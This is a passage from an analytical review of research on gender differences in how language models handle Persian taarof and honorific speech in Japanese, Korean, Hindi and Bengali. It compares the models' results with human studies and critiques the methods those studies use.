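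The stereotyped reasons are better evidence. A model that refuses a woman's lunch because of "our genders" is doing more than performing taarof a little more intensely. But the researchers assume that the relevant taarof norms are the same for both sexes, and the benchmark builds that assumption into its expected responses without testing it. A man in Tehran might insist on paying for a woman both because of taarof and because he thinks that men should pay, and a model that gave the second reason would then be describing him accurately.

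After presenting the stereotyped replies, the researchers ask whether the models distort Iranian social expectations or accurately reflect real differences. They leave the question unanswered, which is right given their evidence. The experiment gives fairly good grounds for believing that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku treated female and male users differently in these role-plays, but much weaker grounds for calling all of the difference a bias.

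### What training did to the gap

The same researchers showed that a model can learn taarof quickly, which raises the question of whether training would also remove the gender gap. After preference training, Llama 3 passed 62 of the 78 scenarios that call for taarof (79.5 percent), compared with 29 before. It also passed 19 of the 27 scenarios where taarof is out of place, up from 17, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

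The researchers did not report the size of any gender gap in the trained model. They chose Llama 3 because it was openly available and did best on taarof among the open models, but it had no significant gap before training. Even a small gap after training would therefore be little evidence of how to correct GPT-4o or Claude.

A better average does not guarantee equal treatment. A model that averages 79.5 percent over equal numbers of male and female users could pass 86 percent of scenes with women and 73 percent with men, the same 13-point gap as before.

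The training material might have spread the stereotypes. The researchers collected replies from all five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled them as appropriate or inappropriate using the benchmark's method. If the judge approved a reply that insisted on paying because men should pay, that reply could have entered the training set as a good example. The researchers also added replies written by GPT-4, which they filtered by hand for quality and fit with Persian norms, but they do not mention removing stereotyped reasons.

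The few printed replies from trained models give no sign of this. In the two popcorn scenes, one trained version of Llama 3 insists on paying because the woman is a guest, and another tells the man that it is "my turn this time". Neither reply mentions gender. But the two versions had different training, so the replies do not form a matched pair. Running the 110 pairs again on each trained model would take only 220 prompts per model and answer the question directly.

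### Stereotype tests in Persian

If the taarof gap comes from stereotypes, the same models might also show stereotypes in other Persian tasks. In *PBBQ*, Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2025) built a large test for stereotypes in Persian. They asked 250 people whether they had heard or believed each of 307 stereotypes, kept the 233 most widely accepted, and wrote more than 37,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions follow a short passage that does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". Others follow a passage that states the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

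On the gender questions, eight models averaged 76 percent correct when the passage did not contain the answer, the best result among the 16 topics. When it did, they averaged only 45 percent, one of the worst results, perhaps because they chose "unknown" too often. As expected, they also leaned modestly toward stereotypes about women and men, and were 7.6 percentage points more accurate when the stated answer fitted one.

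GPT-4o took both this test and the taarof test, and the results do not agree. Across all 16 topics, it was about 6 points less accurate when the stated answer fitted a stereotype, though the result for gender alone could be different. A model may also resist stereotypes on multiple-choice questions, which test whether it can read a passage correctly, but use them freely when it has to speak as a friend at a restaurant. In the role-play, it has to invent a reason and can easily fall back on a stereotype.

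Farsi and colleagues also compared the models' preferences with people's. They asked 250 participants whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, then measured how far each model's choices differed from their answers. Maral, a model adapted to Persian, came closest. But Maral chose almost at random throughout the test, so the match may mean only that both it and the participants were fairly evenly divided. More importantly for taarof, the survey measured what people believe rather than how they behave, and an Iranian who agrees that men should pay may still fight as hard over the bill with a man as with a woman.

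Kalhor and Bahrak instead compared some of their results with facts about Iranian society. They requested 100 names for each of 96 descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no women's names for students of engineering, although many Iranian engineering graduates are women. Kalhor and Bahrak cite a UNESCO figure of about 70 percent, which is surprising enough to need checking. For nurses and psychologists, the models' preference for women's names matched the direction of Iranian employment statistics. Without outside information about Iran, a reader could not tell that the models reflected local reality in one case and apparently missed it in the other.

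Their summary measure does not capture that distinction. For each description, it calculates |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of women's names. The result is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the names belong to one sex. It then averages these values over a domain such as professions. A model that made every carpenter a man would score 1 for that profession even if every carpenter in Iran were a man. A gender gap in taarof has the same limitation because it measures distance from equal treatment, not from Iranian practice.

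It is also unclear whether using Persian makes stereotypes stronger. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender differences were consistently greater in Persian than in English, but they also report that their measure was higher in English for every model except Gemini. These statements cannot both be true without qualification. The question matters for taarof because Persian prompts greatly improved the models' scores, but nobody has reported how they affected the gender gap.

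A third set of experiments comes closest in design to the taarof pairs. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models in Farsi*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as a man or as a woman, described an event in Persian (Farsi), and asked what emotion they would feel. The models attributed anger and fear somewhat more often to men, and joy and relief more often to women. When a model playing a man answered "anger" to an event, a model playing a woman gave the same answer only 23 percent of the time. The gender a model is told to play can therefore change its answers, which is a reason to record that gender in a test of taarof.

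The question-answering results in that work were less consistent. When the passage did not contain the answer, Llama 2 favoured stereotypes and Mistral leaned against them. Both models often failed to answer correctly even when the passage did contain the answer, so these differences may reflect poor Persian more than bias. Saffari and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences from English reflect Iranian culture or a shortage of Persian text in the training data. GPT-4o's reply about lunch is uncertain in the same way. It may reflect a real Iranian norm, or it may reflect a foreigner's idea of Iranian offices because the model had little information about them.

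### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gender pairs on models from 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on the 2025 results for its discussion of taarof. *TARAZ* included newer systems, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tested them with general questions about Persian culture, not matched pairs.

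Newer models could have smaller or larger gaps. If a model gave the expected response 95 percent of the time overall, its gap could be no larger than 10 points, because a score cannot exceed 100. But a model that had learned more about Iran might also have learned more about how Iranians treat women and men, which could widen its gap for a good reason.

According to the survey, models with memory and access to personal information should adapt better to a user's own norms, though it found little evidence of this so far. Such a model could often infer a user's gender from a name or an earlier conversation. The difference that GPT-4o showed when a prompt included "I am a woman" could then appear in ordinary conversations, where the user has not mentioned gender and has no reason to suspect that it affected the reply.

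## What studies of Iranian speakers say about gender and taarof

The benchmark does not measure the gender gap that Iranians show on the same scenarios, so evidence of how Iranians treat women and men has to come from studies of other conversations. These studies are small, and the most detailed one compares female and male speakers, while the benchmark mostly compares how models respond to female and male addressees.

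### Buying a watch and praising a garden

For a master's thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, *The Use of "Taarof"*, Pourmohammadi (2018) recruited 30 women and 30 men in Iran in the summer of 2017. Half of each group were in their twenties and half were between 40 and 59. The participants answered a questionnaire about taarof and then acted out two conversations in pairs. In the first, a customer bargains with a shop assistant who is keen to sell an expensive replacement for the customer's stopped watch. In the second, someone congratulates the winner of a city award for planting a community garden and offers to help with the work.

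Pourmohammadi recorded the conversations and counted the set phrases of taarof, such as *ghabel nadare* ("it doesn't cost anything") and *dar khedmat hastam* ("I'm at your service"):

| Conversation | Men | Women | Probability by chance | Aged 20–29 | Aged 40–59 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a watch | 199 | 148 | 0.34 | 71 | 276 | below 0.001 |
| Praising a garden | 109 | 171 | 0.17 | 72 | 208 | 0.002 |
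| Both | 308 | 319 | – | 143 | 484 | – |

Men used more taarof in the shop conversation and women used more in the one about the garden, but neither difference was statistically significant. The totals across both conversations were almost equal. Age mattered far more, since the older participants used over three times as many taarof phrases as the younger ones.

In the shop, men averaged 6.6 phrases each and women 4.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not prove that women and men behave alike. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from men using about five more phrases per conversation to women using about two more.

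Makarova and Pourmohammadi also published this research in two journal articles. The group sizes, age ranges and methods match those of the thesis, so all three publications almost certainly describe the same 60 people and should count as one study. In the abstract of their article on gender, they report that women produced fewer taarof expressions than men in the shopping dialogues. This matches the counts in the thesis, but the abstract does not mention that the difference was compatible with chance in the thesis, or that women produced more taarof expressions than men in the other conversation.

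Men used 51 more phrases than women in the shop, and two phrases account for 42 of those. Men said *ghabel nadare* 41 times and women 21 times, and men said *salamat bashid* ("be healthy") 23 times and women once. But *ghabel nadare* is typically a seller's line, and Pourmohammadi does not report how many men and women played the shop assistant. If more men did, the role may partly explain the difference.

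The difference in *salamat bashid* is more likely to be real. Men also used it 11 times in the garden conversation, where women never did, bringing the total to 34 uses by men and 1 by women. A few talkative men could have produced many of the 34, but the pattern appeared in both conversations. In the garden conversation, women more often said *mamnoon* ("thank you") and *kar khasi nabood* ("it wasn't anything special"). Women and men may therefore do similar amounts of taarof in partly different words, which the benchmark's pass-or-fail scores would not show.

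Pourmohammadi paired people by age and does not say whether men spoke to men or to women, so we can't tell from these conversations how the addressee's gender affects taarof. If most pairs were of the same sex, the finding that men used more taarof in the shop would also mean that men received more of it.

### Who took part

The thesis's participant list shows that the women and men differed in more than gender. The older men were 51.5 years old on average and the older women 46.2. Because older people used much more taarof, this age gap could have raised the men's counts. Sixteen of the women and five of the men were teachers, and 14 women and eight men had a postgraduate degree. If teachers speak more formally than other people, that would have raised the women's counts.

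The age comparison has a similar weakness. Most participants came from two cities, Mashhad in the north-east and Kerman in the south-east. Ten of the older participants were born in Kerman but none of the younger ones were, so part of the difference between generations may be regional. Pourmohammadi also points out that the young people spoke only to each other, which gave them less reason to show great respect. A 22-year-old might have used far more taarof when serving a man of 55 than they did with a classmate.

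Class is even harder to assess. Pourmohammadi recruited willing people in parks, shopping centres and similar places, and three-quarters of the participants had a degree. She asked them how education, wealth and region affect taarof, but her thesis does not compare participants on any of these. She warns readers to be extremely cautious about applying the results to Iranians in general.

These limits also matter when judging a model. A prompt that mentions only "a woman" doesn't give her age, and in this study age made a much larger difference than gender. If a model treats the women in the benchmark as older than the men, its responses to them might be more deferential for that reason alone.

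### Disliking a custom and following it

The questionnaire showed clearer gender differences than the conversations. The table gives the number of people in each group of 30 who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement. The probabilities come from Pourmohammadi's comparison of the full five-point ratings.

| Statement | Men | Women | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taarof is beautiful | 19 | 6 | 0.001 |
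| Taarof makes people feel better | 21 | 10 | 0.0006 |
| Taarof makes communication too difficult | 11 | 19 | 0.004 |
| Iranians in Iran should discard taarof | 9 | 13 | 0.02 |
| Taarof is an important part of Iranian culture | 27 | 26 | 0.48 |

Women disliked taarof more than men did but used it about as much. Pourmohammadi suggests that Iranian society puts more pressure on women to be polite, and that their dislike is a mild protest against the norms imposed on them. This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire gives it little support. Women reported feeling pressure to use taarof somewhat more often than men did, but the difference was not significant.

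The participants' estimates of their own behaviour are less useful. Pourmohammadi reports that women said they used taarof less often than men, but the figures in the table are inconsistent. The table gives a total of 28 participants who answered "often", but lists only 15 men and two women.

An earlier thesis, *Socio-Cultural Attitudes to Ta'arof among Iranian Immigrants in Canada* (Haghighat, 2016), surveyed 60 people in Saskatoon. Pourmohammadi, who based her questionnaire on that survey, reports that women were again more negative about taarof than men. Immigrants who had lived in Canada for a long time also used taarof less and liked it less than recent arrivals. Researchers who want human answers to compare with a model's should therefore be careful about recruiting Iranians abroad, who may answer differently from people in Iran.

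### Complaints, apologies and comfort in Kermanshah

*A Socio-linguistic Survey on Females' Politeness Strategies* (Keikhaie and Mozaffari, 2013) comes closer to the benchmark's design because it varied the addressee's gender. Thirty female and 30 male students at Razi University in Kermanshah, western Iran, wrote what they would say or do in nine everyday situations, once if the other person were a woman and once if the other person were a man. Each situation therefore formed a matched pair, but the situations tested complaining, apologising and comforting, not taarof.

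Keikhaie and Mozaffari conclude that both sexes are more polite to women. Some of their results support this strongly, but others point the other way:

| Who replied, and to what | Response | To a woman | To a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men pushed by a stranger | Made no complaint | 66% | 6% |
| Men whose friend broke a promise | Made no complaint | 46% | 6% |
| Women whose friend forgot their lunch card | Made no complaint | 46% | 23% |
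| Women who stepped on a stranger's foot | Gave a long apology | 56% | 86% |
| Men who spilled food on a stranger | Offered to make up for it | 13% | 56% |

The study has no significance tests, but its largest difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About 20 of the 30 men would let a push from a woman pass without complaint, and about two would do so for a man. Even if no man would let both pass, McNemar's test would put the probability of such a result by chance at around 1 in 10,000.

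When complaining to someone who had wronged them, both women and men were generally gentler if that person was a woman, which suggests special consideration for women. But when apologising to a stranger, both apologised at greater length to the opposite sex, which looks more like formality between the sexes. Either pattern would make a model that defaults to a male role more polite to a female user, so a researcher could distinguish the two patterns only by stating that the model is playing a woman.

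The spilled food situation comes closest to taarof because it involves an offer. Men often offered to clean or wash another man's clothes, and Keikhaie and Mozaffari suggest that Iranian culture makes it hard for a man to offer the same to a woman he does not know. If so, a man may make fewer offers to a woman even when he is trying to be more polite to her, because some offers would be too familiar.

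According to Keikhaie and Mozaffari, the male students also said they treat women more politely because women are more sensitive and weak and need someone to take care of them. This is benevolent sexism from Iranian men, and it closely resembles Claude's reason for not letting a woman stay alone at the camp. So a model that gives such a reason is not necessarily imposing a foreign idea on Iran. But Keikhaie and Mozaffari do not say how many students gave this reason, and even if it was common among male students in one city, it may be much less common elsewhere.

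The study has other limitations. The students answered for a woman and a man side by side, so they could easily have guessed that the study was about gender and exaggerated the contrast. They also wrote down what they would do, which may differ from how they behave when someone pushes them in the street. The published results are also not fully consistent. In the table for men, 83 percent frown at a female friend who forgot their lunch card, but in the text the same 83 percent make no complaint.

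### What the benchmark's own citations support

Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite several studies of gender and taarof, which address different questions. They cite Shabnam Shiri's 2023 University of Saskatchewan thesis, *Politeness among Iranians*, for the claim that Iranians may use more taarof with women. This claim is the most relevant to their experiment because it concerns the addressee's gender. They quote no figure from the thesis to compare with the models' gap.

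They cite Pourmohammadi's thesis and a 2021 article by Farzad Sharifian and Ahmad Izadi to support the broader idea that gender influences taarof. The thesis supports this idea for attitudes and a few phrases, but not for the overall amount of taarof. The article is about gender differences in the hedges and other expressions Persian speakers use to soften refusals. People can differ in how they soften a refusal while refusing equally often. For example, "No, thank you" and "I'm so ashamed to trouble you, perhaps another time" both decline a dinner invitation, and both should pass the benchmark's test.

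Sorted by whose gender they concern, the findings look like this:

| What the researchers studied | Speaker gender | Addressee gender | About taarof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases in acted conversations | No clear overall difference | Not reported | Yes |
| Answers to a questionnaire | Men more positive | Not applicable | Attitudes only |
| Softening expressions in refusals | Main comparison | Not the main comparison | Yes |
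| Written complaints, apologies and comforting | Both sexes took part | Usually more polite to women, with exceptions | No |
| Shiri's thesis, as the benchmark's creators cite it | Not the point cited | More taarof towards women | Yes |

The last two rows are relevant to pairs in which only the user's gender changes, such as the neighbour's dinner invitation. They make the direction of the models' gap plausible. The first row is relevant to the pair in which the CEO's gender changes. It gives no reason to expect a female CEO to refuse a glass of water more or less often than a male CEO.

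The Kermanshah results also weaken the argument that a gap of 12 to 14 points is large enough to suggest bias. Men's answers about the push differed by 60 points according to the stranger's gender, and their offers after spilling food differed by 43 points in the opposite direction. These were not taarof scenarios, so neither figure provides the missing baseline for judging that gap. But they show that Iranians can report treating women and men very differently in an ordinary encounter, and that the direction of the difference can depend on the situation.

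### One rule, used unequally

Even if Iranians use more taarof with women, the rules may be the same for everyone. Suppose nearly all Iranians agree that a guest should refuse the first offer of tea, whoever makes it. Guests might still refuse 90 percent of first offers from women and 75 percent of those from men, because they are more careful with women or more relaxed with men.

Shiri's claim that people use more taarof with women is compatible with the benchmark's premise that the expected response does not depend on gender. A model with a 15-point gap would be copying what people do, while a model with no gap would be following what they think is required. Which is better depends on what the user asked for, and a prompt to play an Iranian neighbour does not make that clear.

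The human studies mostly measured usage and attitudes, and it is easy to confuse how people use taarof with how they think it should be used. In Pourmohammadi's study, for example, 49 of the 60 participants agreed that gender influences the use of taarof. They may have meant that women and men behave differently, that people treat them differently, or that they ought to. The statement also doesn't specify who does more taarof, so two people could agree with it while holding opposite views.

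Some evidence suggests that the norm is not fully gender-neutral. Pourmohammadi, citing other work by Izadi, writes that Iranians must show verbal respect to women, as well as to clients, older people and those with recognised achievements. This is an obligation rather than a habit, but it can still fit the benchmark if it affects only how much respect people should show. Everyone should then refuse the tea at first, but perhaps more elaborately when a woman offers it. A pass-or-fail score would show a difference only if the stronger obligation made people more likely to refuse at all.

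### Customs that openly depend on gender

Outside taarof, some Iranian norms differ for women and men. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei et al., 2024) collects 1,699 social norms and labels each as expected, normal or taboo in Iran. It attaches a gender to 161 of them. For example, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for a man but taboo for a woman. An unmarried Muslim woman is expected to get her father's consent before her wedding, and travelling abroad without a spouse's permission is taboo for women.

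Some of these norms have the force of law, unlike the custom of politely refusing tea. Saffari and colleagues describe the father's permission as a legal restriction. They also list going out without a hijab as taboo for women, but Pourmohammadi describes Iranian women who walked outside with their heads uncovered in protest. Labeling an act "taboo" therefore doesn't mean that every woman avoids it or thinks it is wrong.

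The 161 norms make up about 9 percent of the dataset. This share is not an estimate of how many Iranian norms depend on gender, because Saffari and colleagues had Claude draft most of the norms and asked it for ones whose labels could change with a person's characteristics. Native speakers then removed or edited unsuitable entries and added others. Three Iranian students living abroad, two men and one woman, chose the labels by majority vote, so the men could outvote the woman even on how women should behave. The three agreed fairly well on what was taboo but much less on what was normal. Saffari and colleagues also noticed a difference in agreement between the male and female annotators, which they think may come from the role of gender in interpreting norms.

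None of the gendered examples involves offering, refusing or insisting, so they do not contradict the benchmark's claim about taarof. But a norm about contact between women and men can apply in the same scene as taarof, as it might in the neighbour's dinner invitation. This is much less of a problem when someone buys popcorn for a friend. The claim that men and women are expected to respond in the same way is therefore safer for some of the benchmark's topics than for others.

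When GPT-4o refused to share a female co-worker's lunch, it may have applied a norm of this kind to a situation where Iranians would not. It also made the opposite mistake in the tests by Saffari and colleagues, classifying travel abroad without a spouse's permission as expected behaviour for a woman, although the annotators had labelled it taboo.

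## Respect built into grammar: Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali

A Persian speaker can turn down a shared lunch in many ways, so the taarof benchmark needs a judge to decide whether a reply follows the custom. Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali express much of their politeness through verb forms, which anyone who knows the grammar can identify. Two groups of researchers have used this to look for gender effects. One group gave models fill-in-the-blank sentences in Japanese and Korean. The other counted respectful forms in thousands of Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia articles and compared the counts with what models wrote, using existing text as the baseline instead of human participants.

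### One verb, several levels of respect

English has one form of "She is a doctor", but a Hindi speaker must choose between *vah chikitsak hai*, which shows the doctor no special respect, and *ve chikitsak hain*, which honours her by using plural forms for one person. In Hindi script, the verbs *hai* and *hain* differ by one dot. Bengali forces the same choice between *se bolechhe* and *tini bolechhen* for "She has said".

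Japanese and Korean speakers choose too, but their most common choice shows respect for the listener instead of the person they are talking about:

| Language | Meaning | Familiar or plain | Polite or respectful | Who receives the respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | "I will study" | *benkyō suru* | *benkyō shimasu* | The listener |
| Korean | "I will study" | *gongbuhae* | *gongbuhaeyo*, *gongbuhamnida* | The listener |
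| Hindi | "She is a doctor" | *vah chikitsak hai* | *ve chikitsak hain* | The doctor |
| Bengali | "She has said" | *se bolechhe* | *tini bolechhen* | The woman who spoke |

Linguists use the term "speech levels" for forms that depend on the listener. Korean has six. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which describes training material for a banking chatbot, leaves out two because Koreans now use them less. Three of the remaining four matter here: *hae* is familiar, *haeyo* is polite but fairly relaxed, and *hapsyo* is formal.

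Both languages also have verb forms that depend on who performs the action. *J-UniMorph* (2024), a catalogue of Japanese verb forms, distinguishes a polite form, which shows respect for the listener, from a respectful form, which raises the person acting, and a humble form, which lowers the speaker. For example, "to do" is *shimasu* in the polite form, *nasaru* in the respectful form and *itasu* in the humble form. Korean speakers show respect for the person acting by adding *-si-* to the verb. A sentence can therefore show respect for the listener, the person it describes, both or neither.

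If a model writes *hain* for a male doctor and *hai* for a female doctor in otherwise identical biographies, the gender effect appears only in the verb and its pronoun. The doctor here is the person spoken about, rather than the speaker or the addressee, and the published taarof pairs do not vary that person's gender.

Hindi verbs can also show whether that person is a woman or a man. "Was" is *thī* for a woman and *thā* for a man. *Since Lawyers are Males* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses matched pairs that differ only in such endings. In one pair, a boss called an employee because "she" or "he" had got lost, and the model had to say who was lost. It could be either person, but GPT-4o changed its answer with the gender of the verb in 87.8 percent of the Hindi queries. In English, 33.4 percent of its answers showed this bias.

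Honorifics may have complicated that test. Both versions use the non-honorific verb, which a Hindi speaker might avoid for a boss, so the verb is a clue that the employee was lost. But this clue is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why gender changed the answer.

### Filling in "he" or "she"

Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, tested masked language models, an older type that learns by filling in words missing from a text. They gave the models sentences of the form "___ said, 'I will study'" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. For each language, they used the ten most downloaded models that treat each pronoun as a single unit. The largest had 562 million parameters and none was a chatbot, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

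The template has a speaker, who is quoted, and a narrator, who reports the speaker's words. In *"benkyō shimasu" to itta*, the speaker's verb is polite and the narrator's verb, "said", is plain. *"Benkyō suru" to iimashita* reverses this. The researchers varied the two verbs separately so they could distinguish how models associate gender with a person's own speech from how they associate it with speech about that person. For Japanese, they combined 142 verbs from a language exam with six speaker forms and five narrator forms, making 4,260 sentences. For Korean, they combined 107 verbs with six speaker forms and six narrator forms, making 3,852.

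They scored each sentence as log *p*(she) − log *p*(he), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word in the blank. If a model gives "he" 40 percent and "she" 20 percent, the score is about −0.7. They then compared the average scores across levels:

| Whose verb varied | Most female level | Most male level |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Japanese | Polite (*shimasu*) | Respectful (*nasaru*) |
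| Speaker, Korean | *Haeyo* | *Hapsyo* with *-si-* |
| Narrator, Japanese | Polite | Rough forms ending in *ze* or *zo* |
| Narrator, Korean | *Haeyo* | *Hapsyo* with *-si-* |

*Haeyo* was the "most female" level only relative to the others. For the quoted speaker, the average score was negative at every level, so "he" was still more likely than "she" on average, even with *haeyo*. "He" was also more likely overall in all ten Korean models and seven of the ten Japanese ones. One reason may be that *geunyeo*, the Korean word for "she", is used mostly in written prose.

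A general preference for "he" does not spoil the comparison between levels. By Bayes' rule, the score is the sum of two parts:

log [*p*(level | she) / *p*(level | he)] + log [*p*(she) / *p*(he)]

Because the second part is the same for every level, a difference between two levels reflects how strongly the model associates each with women or men, provided the model's probabilities are roughly consistent with one another. The taarof pairs do the reverse, since they fix the gender and measure the behaviour.

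The differences between levels were statistically significant in both languages. The F values for the speaker were 8.9 in Japanese and 13 in Korean, and those for the narrator were 20 in Japanese and 17 in Korean. The largest of the four p-values was 2 in 100 million. These figures seem to come from a calculation that treats every sentence as a separate observation, although all the sentences in a language share one template and a limited set of verbs. They are good evidence that the levels differ within this template, but weak evidence that other sentences would give the same result.

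The results for quoted speakers who use respectful forms are also hard to interpret. *Nasaru* shows respect for the person who acts, and Japanese speakers do not use it for themselves, so nobody would say *benkyō nasaru* for "I will study". Because Japanese often omits the subject, a reader would think the words were about someone else, such as a professor. The Korean marker *-si-* has the same restriction. Steinborn and colleagues did not use the humble form for the narrator's verb because it describes only one's own actions, but they let the speaker use the respectful form. In both languages, the most male level for speakers therefore comes from sentences that do not have their intended meaning.

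A narrator's polite ending, as in *iimashita*, is polite to the narrator's listener but does not honour the woman being quoted. Only the respectful forms, *osshatta* in Japanese and verbs with *-si-* in Korean, honour the person who spoke. The Korean models leaned most towards "he" when the narrator used *-si-*, which is the clearest sign in the study that a model associated receiving respect with being a man. The Japanese models did not show this pattern.

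### Real speech and written speech

Linguists have found that Japanese and Korean speakers generally expect women to speak more politely than men. The models reproduced part of this pattern by associating the relaxed polite forms with women. They may have learned this from women's actual speech or from how writers portray it.

How women and men are expected to talk can be very different from how they do talk. Japanese has a recognisable "women's language", with soft sentence endings such as *-wa*. According to Kiyohara (2026), in *Suggesting a Language-Specific Gender Perspective for AI Translation Research*, it is common in fiction and translated books, but women use it much less in real life and often mix it with masculine forms. *Is Japanese gendered language used on Twitter*, a large study of tweets, likewise argues that ideas about how women and men should talk still dominate accounts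 of how they do.

Kiyohara gives an example from Hitomi Kanehara's novel *Autofiction*, whose heroine is furious with a woman she suspects of wanting her husband. In the original Japanese, the heroine uses blunt masculine forms, including *omae* for "you". The translation program DeepL, used to put the English translation back into Japanese, gave her the soft endings *-wa* and *-ne*. One passage cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a system trained on written Japanese could follow its training text closely and still misrepresent Japanese women.

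### Honorifics and a cyberbullying detector

Steinborn and colleagues also looked for practical consequences by testing the most downloaded Japanese cyberbullying detector on 979 tweets, about half of them abusive. They added a note to each tweet saying that someone had told this to "him" or "her". They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of abusive tweets the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and which equals 1 for a perfect detector.

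| Note added to every tweet | Target is "he" | Target is "she" |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The pronoun only | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| "Told", with a rough, plain or polite verb | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Told", with a respectful verb | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The researchers interpret the gap between 0.99 and 0.20 as a strong gender bias that a bully could exploit. The detector clearly responded to gender, but the size of this gap is doubtful. Abusive and harmless tweets received the same note, so the note doesn't indicate which tweets are abusive. It could raise the score from 0.40 to 0.99 only if the detector had already ranked the tweets almost perfectly but issued too few warnings.

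The 0.69 for "he" may not mean the detector works well for men either, since flagging every tweet would score 0.67 on a set evenly split between abusive and harmless tweets. The detector may have caught most abuse of men only because it also flagged harmless tweets addressed to them. Reporting missed abuse and wrongly flagged tweets separately would have shown whether this happened.

Steinborn and colleagues easily reduced the problem by training another model on just eight tweets and 384 variants of them with different pronouns and politeness levels. That model scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on every combination of pronoun and politeness level, with almost no difference between "he" and "she".

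### Speech levels in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the fill-in-the-blank test on current chatbots. More recent studies test whether models can keep to a speech level at all. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, told 11 models to answer drivers' questions in *hae*, *haeyo* or *hapsyo*. The models generally stayed polite but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

Model judges made the same mistake. Their agreement with human markers on speech levels rose from 0.69 to 0.94 after Jeong and colleagues added a rule that checks the ending of each sentence. For GPT-5-mini, agreement on *hapsyo* rose by 52 percentage points. In the older Korean models, *haeyo* was most strongly associated with women and *hapsyo* with *-si-* was most strongly associated with men. A model judge that confuses the two levels could therefore miss a gender effect that a check of verb endings would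 catch.

Recent Japanese tests focus on status. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, tested models on emails in six kinds of status relationship and found that the models still miss cultural nuances. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model might have to choose the right verb form for a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. The wrong options have the same meaning but the wrong level of respect. Making the manager a woman in one version and a man in the other would turn such an item into a matched pair.

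A gender effect might also depend on what other information the prompt contains. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese. The translations suited Japanese readers better when the prompt was tailored to Japanese culture, for example by explaining its business norms. If the prompt includes only the fact that the recipient is a woman, the model has less context and may rely more heavily on her gender.

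The closest recent evidence on gender in these languages concerns personality. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional women were than men in models' portrayals, and compared this with human data. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, showed a difference of 0.16 standard deviations in Korean, compared with 0.41 for people. Syn-Pro, a Japanese model, matched the human difference overall but distributed it very differently among traits such as anxiety and sentimentality. Newer models therefore do not always exaggerate gender differences, but a model that understates personality differences may still treat women and men differently in its verb endings.

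### Women and men on Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first studied how people write in Hindi and Bengali. They collected more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, nearly all about people and a few about gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o read the opening of each article and recorded whether it used honorific pronouns and verbs. It also recorded eight features of the article's subject, including gender, age, fame and whether the subject came from the same culture as the language.

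Honorifics appeared in 77.9 percent of the Hindi articles and 86.6 percent of the Bengali ones. In both languages, men received them more often than women:

| | Hindi, men | Hindi, women | Bengali, men | Bengali, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific articles for each non-honorific one | 4.52 | 2.12 | 7.37 | 5.50 |
| Share of articles with honorifics | 82% | 68% | 88% | 85% |
| Regression coefficient | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

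The Hindi gap of 14 percentage points is about as large as GPT-4o's gap in taarof, but it favours men. The Bengali gap is only 3 to 4 points.

The coefficients come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature relates to honorifics while holding the others constant. The negative coefficient for women in Hindi is misleading on its own, because Hindi editors still use honorifics for about two-thirds of women. The difference between the male and female coefficients, 0.79 in Hindi and 0.19 in Bengali, is more useful. Since *e*^0.79 is about 2.2, the odds of an honorific in Hindi were about 2.2 times as high for a man as for a woman with the same recorded features.

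Before adjustment, the Hindi odds were 2.1 times as high for men (4.52/2.12). If the researchers entered all the features in one regression, as their description suggests, those features explained none of the Hindi gap. In Bengali, the adjustment reduced the ratio from 1.3 to 1.2.

That makes the Hindi gap harder to dismiss, but the recorded features are crude. GPT-4o labelled 97 percent of the Hindi subjects "famous", so a prime minister and a minor television actor usually fall into the same category. "Modern" means anyone after 1800, which covers 94 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the regression does not include profession or social class.

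An invented example shows how profession could produce a gender gap in honorifics. Suppose Hindi editors use honorifics for 90 percent of politicians and 60 percent of film actors, regardless of gender. If 70 percent of the men are politicians and 30 percent are actors, and the proportions are reversed for women, then 81 percent of men and 69 percent of women will receive honorifics. That is nearly the gap on Hindi Wikipedia.

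The researchers' own examples, Malala Yousafzai and Rubina Ali, have a similar weakness. Both receive honorifics in the Bengali Wikipedia but not in the Hindi one. However, both became famous as children, and Hindi editors use fewer honorifics for the young. Yousafzai is also Pakistani, and editors in both languages use fewer honorifics for foreigners. Comparing articles about the same people in both languages would at least hold the person constant, and could show whether the drop in honorifics from Bengali to Hindi is larger for women than for men.

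### How reliable were the labels?

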